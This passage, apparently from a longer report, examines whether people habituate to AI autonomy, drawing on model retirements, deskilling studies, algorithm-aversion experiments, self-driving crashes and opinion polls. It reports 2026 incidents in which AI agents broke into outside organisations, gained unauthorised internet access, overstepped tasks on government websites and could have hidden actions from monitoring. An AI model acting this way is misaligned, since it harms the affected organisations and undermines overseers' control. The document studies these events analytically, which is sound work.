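OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. By then only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). This figure understates users' attachment, because only paying subscribers could choose a model, as Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out. If subscribers made up 5% of users, about 2% of them were still choosing GPT-4o. Even so, most people had switched to other models within six months. They may have adapted to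 the newer models, but OpenAI had also made those models warmer in response to complaints, so the decline isn't clear evidence that they adapted.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. The company could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone until 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Nobody asked the users, so the case is not evidence of what they would have given up willingly. But if resistance grows as a baseline forms, people should have minded losing Fable 5 less than they minded losing GPT-4o. A researcher could test this by comparing complaints per user, though the two models also differed in how many people treated them as a companion.

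When Fable 5 returned in July, it had a new safety filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often and passed them to an older model. Only people who had used Fable 5 in June could compare the two versions. If they complained more than new users about the same rate of blocked requests, that would be a small demonstration that people judge restrictions against the baseline they are used to.

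### The price of a month without AI

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked US users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person got one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers estimated that in March 2026 users would have wanted $124.50 on average, but half would have accepted about $11. Of those offered $500, 12% turned it down. Frequent use was the best predictor of a high price.

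For most people, then, giving up AI would hardly be a sacrifice, and any strong resistance comes from a minority. Valuations have grown since July 2025, when the average was $98 and the median was about $3 or less. But the tools also improved over those months, which would justify a higher price even if people weigh losses the same way as before. Nguyen's update in *What is generative AI worth?* adds that individual valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026, which doesn't fit an attachment that simply deepens with time.

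No one in these surveys gave anything up, and people tend to overestimate how long a loss will bother them. The researchers also didn't ask what people would pay to get AI tools if they didn't have them, so the surveys can't measure loss aversion, which is the gap between that price and the amount people would accept to give the tools up. A month without any AI is also a far greater loss than a month of approving refunds by hand.

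### When only autonomy shrinks

GPT-4o and Fable 5 users lost a whole model, whereas the owner who turns off automatic refunds keeps her assistant, which can still prepare refunds for her to approve. Researchers need cases like hers, in which the system stays and only its autonomy is reduced, to learn how people react to that kind of change.

Tesla's recall of about two million US cars in December 2023 comes close to taking back granted autonomy. A software update added stronger controls and warnings to keep drivers attentive while Autopilot was steering, so the cars kept their abilities but required more supervision. A few months later, the US road safety regulator noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. The share of drivers who reversed it would directly measure resistance, although drivers could also have reversed it because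 they disliked the alarms.

Claude Code's auto mode also took back autonomy that users had granted, by suspending rules that allowed every Python command. Anthropic could count how many users with such a rule switched to another mode, and compare them with similar users who had never written one but faced the same check. If those who had written the rule switched more often, people may mind losing a freedom more than never having had it. But people who wrote broad rules probably disliked checks to begin with. A fair test would suspend the rule for a random half of them and see who asked for it back. Even then, auto mode removes most permission prompts at the same time, so its users also gain a convenience.

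### Needing the tool

People may also resist because they can no longer manage without help. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021. The centres used the AI on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

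Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The true drop could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

Need of this kind can look exactly like loss aversion. The researchers cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If that figure and the Polish one both applied to the same doctor, her detection rate would rise from 28.4% to 36.5% with AI, then fall to 22.4% if she lost it. She would gain 8.1 points by adopting AI but lose 14.1 by giving it up. She would therefore have 1.7 times as much reason to keep the tool as she had to adopt it, even if she weighed losses and gains equally.

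The Polish result is less certain than the calculation suggests. Patients examined later were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. After the researchers adjusted for both, the odds of finding one were still 31% lower. But they had no comparison centre without AI over the same months, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the findings. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas as before, about 0.06 per examination, though these were so rare that the study could have missed a moderate change.

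The lower detection rate also doesn't prove that the doctors had lost any skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and three months seems a short time to lose skill in. They may have looked less carefully on days without AI because they had got used to its help. Romańczyk himself suspected overreliance, according to Fortune (2025). Doctors who had only become less careful might recover within weeks of losing AI for good, but the study couldn't test this because its doctors kept using AI on other days.

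A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 patients. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates maintained them, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change. Whether the tool weakens unassisted performance remains an open question, because there is only one study on each side and neither randomly assigned doctors to long-term work with or without AI.

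Randomised experiments on simpler tasks support the idea that using AI can create a need for it. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports trials with 1,222 people on problems such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved their results while they had it, but afterwards they did worse without it and gave up more often. According to the newsletter Slow AI, the paper suggests hedonic adaptation as one mechanism, with people changing their sense of how much effort a task should take. If so, people come to need AI partly because their baseline has shifted. The owner could still judge refunds well, but spending ten minutes on a difficult one would now feel like an imposition.

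A business may need automation more because it lacks staff than because it has lost skill. If the owner let go of the clerk who handled refunds, turning off automatic refunds would mean hiring someone, so her refusal would be sensible even if she regretted granting the permission. A vendor could separate need from loss aversion by randomly assigning half of its owners to handle refunds by hand one day a week, with the staff to do it. After six months, it would offer everyone the same discount to turn the feature off. If need were the obstacle, the owners who had kept in practice should accept more often. Need would be a poor explanation if those owners still handled refunds as well as ever but were no more willing to accept the discount than the others.

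## Whether serious incidents reverse the drift

The shop owner may well turn off automatic refunds the day her assistant sends $200 to a fraudster, even if she is very attached to them. Whether the mistake also reverses the drift depends on what else she becomes careful about and how long she stays careful.

If she has only learned that the assistant is worse at refunds than she thought, she should become more careful about refunds and stay that way until she has new evidence. Sensitization would make her warier of everything the assistant does, including the drafts it has always written well, and would wear off without new evidence. Dishabituation would make her start reading the approval prompts she had been clicking through. This effect would also wear off, and it would be weaker after a second or third mistake.

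If the owner is learning from errors, we can also estimate how long her caution should last. She needed about 1,200 correct refunds in a row before she could reasonably stop checking them. If she stops at that point and the next refund is wrong, she needs about 1,900 refunds in all, with only that one error, to be as confident as before, so she should check about 700 more. Her caution has faded faster than the evidence justifies if she stops after a week, and has lasted too long if she is still checking after another 2,000 correct refunds.

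### After an algorithm makes a mistake

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether seeing an algorithm make mistakes causes this tendency. In the first of its five studies, 361 people used data from business students' applications to predict how successful the students had been. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had first watched the model make 15 forecasts, and seen how far off each one was, were less likely to choose the model's.

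In the largest study, 1,036 people estimated where US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. *Reproducing the original findings* reruns the analysis on the original data and reports how many chose the model.

| What people saw first | People | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 267 | 54.3% |
| Their own forecasts and the results | 261 | 60.2% |
| The model's forecasts and the results | 253 | 43.9% |
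| Both | 255 | 41.6% |

Overall, 57% of people chose the model if they hadn't watched it forecast, compared with 43% if they had, and the true drop could be from about 8 to 21 points. The model's performance didn't justify the drop, because its errors were about half as large as people's own. People who saw both sets of forecasts could compare them, yet they were as reluctant to choose the model as those who saw only its forecasts. Seeing their own errors didn't make people less willing to rely on their own forecasts.

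A visible mistake can therefore make people cautious even when they have no good reason to be. But more than 40% still chose the model. Everyone chose within minutes of seeing the errors, so these experiments can't show how long the caution lasts.

People who keep using an algorithm after it makes a bad mistake seem to forgive it. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller had 87 people forecast a river's level ten times, with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. The first advice in both groups was badly wrong, and following it cost people 30% of their starting money. All the later advice was good. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it).

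Right after the bad forecast, people turned away from the algorithm no more than from the expert. But with so few participants, the result is compatible with a difference of up to about 0.27 in either direction, which is large when the average shift was 0.36. Between the second round and the tenth, reliance on the algorithm grew by about 0.3 more than reliance on the expert, a difference that was only just statistically significant. People could see the advisor's average error over 34 earlier periods, so they had good reason to treat the first forecast as an exception.

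Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* reports a similar pattern in 221,000 decisions about insulin doses. Patients used a dosing algorithm less after it made a mistake, but their use rose by more after they made a mistake themselves. A laboratory experiment found the same pattern as Dietvorst and colleagues when people chose once, and the reverse when they chose repeatedly. The shop owner works with her assistant every day, so a wrong refund may put her off for less time than Dietvorst and colleagues' results suggest.

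At least some people seem to forgive an algorithm only if its mistakes stop. *Are engineers more likely to avoid algorithms after they see them err?* describes studies in which 427 people predicted exchange rates or temperatures over nine days with the help of inaccurate algorithms. The engineers among them relied on the algorithms less as the days passed. In the *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* experiments, the aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error got smaller. Both results fit better with people learning how accurate an algorithm is than with a fixed dislike of machines that make mistakes.

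There is less evidence about permissions for AI agents. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 203 people which personal data a simulated assistant could share in 20 situations. In five of these, the assistant asked for data it didn't need. For correct requests, 17.2% of people never chose "always share", compared with 25.6% for mistaken ones. People were judging the mistaken request itself, so this doesn't show that they stay cautious after a mistake. They also had fewer chances to choose "always share" for mistaken requests.

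The proportion who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68% to 79% despite those fewer chances, which shows that many people recognised the mistakes. But when people correctly judged a piece of data unnecessary, they still let the assistant share it 38% of the time.

### Flood insurance after a flood

Researchers have measured how caution fades over much longer periods for other hazards. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used 18 years of records on US flood insurance. Homeowners decide each year whether to buy it, and the government sets the price and doesn't raise it for a home that has flooded, so purchases are a reasonable measure of how much risk people think they face. In communities hit by a major flood, the number of policies rose by up to 9% and then steadily declined. After nine years, the increase was no longer distinguishable from zero.

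Most communities have decades of flood records, so one more flood adds little information. Homeowners who took those records into account would have changed their behaviour much less. Purchases also rose, by about a third as much, in communities that had not flooded but shared a local television market with one that had. This rise was just as large when the two communities had very different flood histories, although that difference should matter to people learning about their own risk. The response looks more like sensitization, in which alarming news makes people more careful whether or not it applies to them.

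The decline could have happened even if nobody forgot the flood, because people move away and the newcomers who replace them never experienced it. Purchases returned to normal faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, which suggests that newcomers were part of the reason. A company with high staff turnover could lose its caution in the same way, even if everyone who witnessed an incident remained careful.

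As with shifting baselines, the number of encounters may matter more than the time elapsed. People make only about nine insurance decisions in nine years, while the shop owner may approve nine refunds in a morning. On the other hand, insurance lapses unless people renew it, whereas a revoked permission stays off until somebody turns it back on, so the inertia that makes autonomy hard to take back would also help keep it from returning.

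### Uber and Cruise

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself, and the employee assigned to supervise it was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, blamed the operator's distraction and criticised Uber for doing too little about operators' complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one.

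Uber stopped all testing on public roads, and eight days after the crash Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. Nine months after the crash, Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh at low speeds and with two employees in each car, reversing the earlier cut in supervision. It never resumed in Arizona, and in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving business.

Other companies became cautious only briefly, if at all. Toyota and Nvidia suspended their tests on public roads, but Waymo kept expanding. In October 2018 California gave it the state's first permit to test without a driver, and in December it launched a paid service in the Phoenix suburbs, including Tempe.

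On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. It went back to some cities in 2024 with people behind the wheel, but it hadn't resumed paid driverless rides when General Motors stopped funding the service that December.

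Waymo kept its permits and got approval to expand five months after the accident. It reported about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 150,000 by October.

In both cases, caution was strong and lasting towards the company responsible but weak towards its main competitor. Learning could explain this difference, since Cruise's lack of candour is poor evidence about Waymo. But a competitor's withdrawal also gives the remaining company a commercial reason to expand, because it leaves customers to win. Because both Uber and Cruise left the business, nobody can tell how long regulators would have kept them under tighter limits.

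### Pauses at AI companies in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Both companies then suspended some of their work.

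| Response | Announced or reported | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning (training by reward) meant for deployment | 18 August | After two weeks |
| OpenAI keeps its largest planned training run on hold | 18 August | 28 August |
| Anthropic halts external hacking evaluations and pauses higher-risk training | 31 August | After several weeks, for the training |
| OpenAI pauses nearly all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 25 September | 1 October |
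| OpenAI shelves the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Open-ended |

OpenAI gave the August dates in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

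The September pause followed an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training restarted 11 days after the pause began.

These pauses were far shorter than Uber's nine months. A shorter pause doesn't in itself show less caution, because engineers can sometimes fix a software fault in days. But the companies themselves decided when to resume, whereas Arizona and California could keep Uber and Cruise off their roads. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI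 told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

Whether the agents returned to the same level of autonomy is a better measure than how long the pause lasted. When OpenAI restarted training in October, it barred internet access. Like Uber's second employee, this restriction doesn't depend on anyone staying alarmed, although the company could lift it later.

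Much of OpenAI's response looks like learning. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Since July, it has also been reviewing its models' activity more widely, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This broad search could reflect sensitization, although one break-in is also a sensible reason to look for others.

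Caution about training didn't extend to every decision about autonomy. Claude Code switched to auto mode by default on 14 August, two weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, though this wasn't necessarily careless, given Anthropic's evidence for its automated check. Not all governments became more cautious either. Adevărul's *OpenAI oprește antrenarea celor mai noi modele* reports that Donald Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to exchange information about AI dangers, but considered the fears exaggerated and indicated that he planned no restrictions of his own.

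None of this shows whether users started reading approval prompts again. A developer whose agents weren't involved in the incidents could find out by comparing its users' behaviour in June and August. Those users would have learned little about the developer's own agent, so if they refused more commands, sensitization or dishabituation would be a likely reason. Sensitization should also make them reject more of the agent's plans, which they had presumably been reading all along, while dishabituation should mainly affect the prompts they had stopped reading.

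### Getting used to incidents

If incidents keep happening, people may habituate to the incidents themselves, and there are some signs of this. By late September, according to Inc. Russia, OpenAI had published reports on six cases of unexpected or worrying behaviour and set up a system for tracking and disclosing them. It also expected to have to pause again. Breaches at three organisations made headlines in July, but on 23 October The Straits Times mentioned OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations only in the last sentence of its report. Many of those notices may concern much milder events, however, so the amount of coverage is a poor measure of habituation.

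OpenAI's response points against habituation, which predicts a weaker response to a later and milder event. The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов* reports that chief executive Sam Altman called the Hugging Face attack the most serious case the company knew of. Yet OpenAI's September pause, which followed a milder incident, covered much more of the company's work than the August one.

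Sensitization could explain the stronger response, but so could learning. The research model got internet access 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, which suggested that the earlier fixes weren't good enough. Publicity may have contributed too, since OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had overstepped their tasks on US government websites.

Flood insurance doesn't show habituation to repeated disasters either. Gallagher found the same rise and decline in communities that flooded more than once. But major floods tend to hit a community years apart, and frequent minor incidents should dull people's reactions more than occasional disasters do.

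Several of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in September were of this minor kind. The US Securities and Exchange Commission said nobody had accessed non-public information, and the Department of Education found no sign that its website or databases were affected. As with NASA's near misses, people may find this reassuring even though the agents went beyond what anyone had asked them to do.

A company can have a routine for handling incidents without being habituated to them, because a fixed procedure can ensure that the twentieth incident is investigated as thoroughly as the first. To test whether it does, outside experts could rate the severity of each incident without knowing its date, then compare the ratings with the company's responses. If equally serious incidents led to weaker measures over time, staff might have become habituated, or they might have learned that such incidents were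 less dangerous than they had feared. Serious harm from a kind of incident they had stopped investigating would count against the second explanation.

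## What surveys show about familiarity and concern

If people were getting used to AI in general, and not just to approval prompts or news of incidents, they should worry about it less as they use it more. Opinion polls could show this decline, but few have asked comparable questions for long, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out. Three American survey series are long enough to be useful, and none shows a lasting fall in concern.

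### Three American series

The Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on a survey conducted with Bentley University about whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's own daily lives, and offers no middle answer.

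| Survey | Negative answers up to June 2026 | Positive answers in 2026 | Middle answers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 37% (Nov 2021), 38% (Dec 2022), 52% (Aug 2023), 51% (Aug 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) | 9% | 37% |
| Gallup | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (May 2026) | 9% | 52% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 34% | Not offered |

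Nearly all of the rise in Pew's series came between December 2022 and August 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pew's 2021 question was worded slightly differently, asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs", but this probably mattered little, because answers to the new wording in December 2022 were almost the same as in 2021.

The figure in Gallup's surveys fell from 40% to 31%, which looked like habituation or like people learning that AI was less harmful than they had feared, but a year later it was back up to 39%. Meanwhile, the share of people who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026.

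The habituation account fits young adults worst. In one YouGov survey, 50% of adults under 30 used AI tools at least weekly, compared with 23% of older adults. Yet the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that concern among people over 30 rose mainly in the first two years of the series, while concern among younger adults was still rising and had reached 55%.

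Worries about jobs may explain much of this. In Gallup's survey, the share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year. Someone can be completely used to AI as a tool and still fear that it will keep her from getting a first job.

### What the wording hides

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys with randomly chosen samples and found more negative than positive answers about AI in every one. But the share of positive answers depended heavily on the options offered. Only 9% chose the positive answer in Pew's and Gallup's surveys, where many people chose the middle one. In an October 2026 poll without a middle option, 42% called AI good for society (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

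Survey answers can be safely compared only within a single series. For example, Quinnipiac's 55% from March 2026 and Gallup's 39% from May are not evidence that worry fell in those two months, because they come from different series.

Between the two Quinnipiac polls in the table, the share of people expecting more harm rose by 11 points, while the share expecting more good fell by 4 and the share with no opinion fell by 7. Part of the rise may therefore come from people who previously had no opinion.

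Answers to another question showed no rise in caution, concern or skepticism. When YouGov (2026) asked people in the spring to tick every feeling about AI that applied to them, 54% ticked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". In the earlier YouGov survey that asked about weekly use, the figures for "cautious" and "concerned" were the same, and 44% ticked "skeptical".

Pew's question could also hide a shifting baseline, because it is about *increased* use, which people presumably judge against what they now consider normal. If concern depended on the gap between the current level of use and that baseline, it would level off as the gap does in the moving-baseline model, even if people had come to accept far more AI than they would have tolerated in 2023. Pew's figures have followed much the same pattern since 2023, but they would also look like this if people had kept the same opinion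 for three years. To tell these explanations apart, a pollster would have to ask every year about a fixed level of autonomy, such as an assistant that pays out money without approval.

### Before and after July 2026

All the survey results in the table date from before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the July incidents can't explain why Americans had become more negative since 2025. Quinnipiac interviewed people on 19–23 March, Gallup on 4–11 May and Pew on 22–28 June.

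Later polls suggest at most a small further rise in concern. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, found that 53% of people expected more harm from AI in their daily lives, down from 55% in March. That question may miss a rise in concern, though, because an agent that hacks a software company could frighten people without changing what they expect from AI in their own daily lives.

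In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share of respondents who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the series began in March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll covered 1,277 people, and if August's was about as large, a three-point gap would arise by chance more than one time in ten. A brief spike in late July could have passed before either poll.

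YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18–21 September, reports a sharper change. It also found that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Democrats and Republicans probably don't differ that much in their experience of AI, so some of the concern may reflect politics rather than familiarity.

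Answers about the pace of AI don't suggest a surge in concern either. In May, 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI development was moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a late September poll in which 64% gave a similar answer. The two pollsters recruit people differently, so the lower figure isn't evidence that concern fell.

People wanted restraint after the incidents. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Labow reports that eight in ten people wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative, but very few wanted to stop AI development completely. Without answers to the same questions from before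 July, we can't tell how much of this concern the incidents caused.

### Does using AI make people worry?

Both AI use and concern about AI rose between Quinnipiac's polls of April 2025 and March 2026. The share of people who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who said they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. The joint rise doesn't by itself show that people start to worry because they try AI and see its faults.

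But national figures can't show whether the people who began using AI are the ones who became more worried. News about jobs or warnings from AI companies could have alarmed users and non-users alike. Use was also growing when concern was lower. YouGov found that the share of Americans who had ever used AI tools rose from 51% in March 2024 to 59% in a later survey, and Gallup describes attitudes as improving in those years.

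Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that 50% of people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to be excited about AI, by 44% to 12%. Age doesn't explain the difference in concern, since younger people claimed more knowledge but were no more likely to be very concerned. Familiarity seems to go with stronger feelings in both directions, whereas habituation would weaken them. However, the poll doesn't settle whether familiarity causes these feelings, since worried people may read more about AI, and people who feel well informed may not be.

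An experiment can separate cause from effect. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave three work tasks in July 2023 to 1,041 working-age people in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts. Participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complex text. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Everyone then answered questions about AI.

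The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make attitudes toward AI more negative, but they found the opposite. People in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to expect benefits from AI, for themselves or in general. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. They were no more afraid of losing their own jobs.

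Habituation is an unlikely explanation, because the survey took about 28 minutes and participants did only three tasks. Learning could explain why people expected more benefit, since most of those who used ChatGPT found it useful. But tidying up an email seems to teach little about whether AI threatens humanity or whether governments should limit it. In Lee and See's terms, these people's trust had little functional specificity, because good results with one function made them more relaxed about others. Their fears may have been vague, and seeing an ordinary tool at work may have corrected them. Even so, the lower support for limits is the clearest sign in this research that a harmless encounter with AI can reduce resistance to much larger uses of it.

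*Use Matters*, a laboratory experiment with 20-minute ChatGPT sessions, also found that use made people more accepting of AI. The effect was greater when participants explored what ChatGPT could do than when they used it for a practical purpose. That fits poorly with calibrated trust, because someone with a practical task is more likely to notice whether the answers are good.

These results are early evidence about autonomy. Haslberger and colleagues measured attitudes right after the tasks, so the change may have faded within days. All their participants had already signed up for ChatGPT, although 23% said they never used it. ChatGPT in July 2023 mostly answered questions, while an agent can delete a user's files. A better study would give a random half of a large group an agent for several months, then ask everyone what they would let an agent do without approval.

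National concern can rise even if using AI reassures people. In a hypothetical example, using AI always makes a person 10 points less likely to be concerned, but bad news between two polls makes everyone 12 points more likely to be concerned. Concern would then rise even among people who started using AI between the polls.

| | First poll | Second poll |
|---|---|---|
| People who use AI | 40% | 60% |
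| Concerned users | 40% | 52% |
| Concerned non-users | 50% | 62% |
| Concerned people overall | 46% | 56% |

AI use and concern about AI have both risen sharply, although using AI reassured every group of new users. If nobody new had started using it, overall concern would have reached 58%, two points higher than it did.

If the 14-point rise in people using AI for research in Quinnipiac's polls consisted entirely of new users, and each became 10 points less likely to be concerned, national concern would fall by 1.4 points. The real effect would probably be even smaller, and Quinnipiac's March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. National trends are therefore too imprecise to show whether familiarity reassures people, and the experiments remain better evidence.

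### Trusting AI with a particular job

General concern about AI is also a poor predictor of which jobs people would hand over to it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% were unwilling to have an AI program as a direct supervisor assigning their tasks and schedules. Fewer, 51%, opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, and 36% supported it.

The poll also asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted both the AI and a human. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, sees this as a lack of trust, but wanting both may be sensible, because two readers who make different mistakes can do better together than the more accurate one alone. Whether it is sensible depends on how much the human adds. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, requiring human approval as well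 as the automated check added almost nothing.

Quinnipiac has no earlier answers to these questions, so its results can't show whether people have become more willing. Gallup has trend data for particular tasks. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI performed worse than people fell by 7 points for driving a car, 6 for giving financial advice and 5 for giving medical advice. It hardly changed for hiring recommendations. Most of the shift was toward thinking AI did about as well as people, rather than better.

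Over the same three years, the share who thought AI did more harm than good barely moved, from 40% to 39%. So people can come to think better of AI's driving without becoming less worried about AI in general. The improvement looks more like learning than habituation, since it differed between tasks and, for driving, came as evidence of Waymo's safety accumulated. Still, many Americans have never seen a driverless car, and some may have changed their answer because the idea had become familiar.

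Thinking that an AI drives as well as a person is also different from riding in a car it drives. Robotaxis are well suited to studying how people move from one to the other, because they reach cities at different times. A pollster could ask the same residents before a launch and several months after it whether they would ride without a driver, and ask the same questions in a city that doesn't have the service yet. Comparing riders with everyone else in a single city would be misleading, because the people who feared the cars most would never have ridden in one.

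### Worried people who use AI anyway

In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people using AI for research rose to 51%, but trust in AI stayed flat. In March 2026, 21% thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, about the same as a year earlier. People can sensibly use a source they don't trust if they check it, so this isn't necessarily the contradiction that Chetan Jaiswal, another computer scientist at Quinnipiac, calls it. Quinnipiac didn't ask whether people check.

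People also tend to see AI as worse for society than for themselves. In the October poll that The Pulse of NH describes, 57% called AI bad for society, while 50% called it good for them personally. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned about their own jobs.

People do not necessarily treat a grave danger as urgent. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

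The shop owner may think that AI is developing too fast and will put clerks out of work, and still let her AI assistant issue refunds, because refusing would add an hour to her workday without slowing AI development. Her worry about society gives her little reason to refuse a permission that suits her shop, so she could grant the assistant many more permissions, one at a time, without changing what she tells pollsters.

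On this evidence, Americans haven't become habituated to AI in their general attitudes, though Pew's wording could hide a shifting baseline. Their behaviour has changed more, but wider use doesn't by itself show habituation, because people may use AI more because it has improved. The stronger signs of habituation come from how people handle approval prompts, and someone who has stopped reading those prompts may still be as worried about AI as before.
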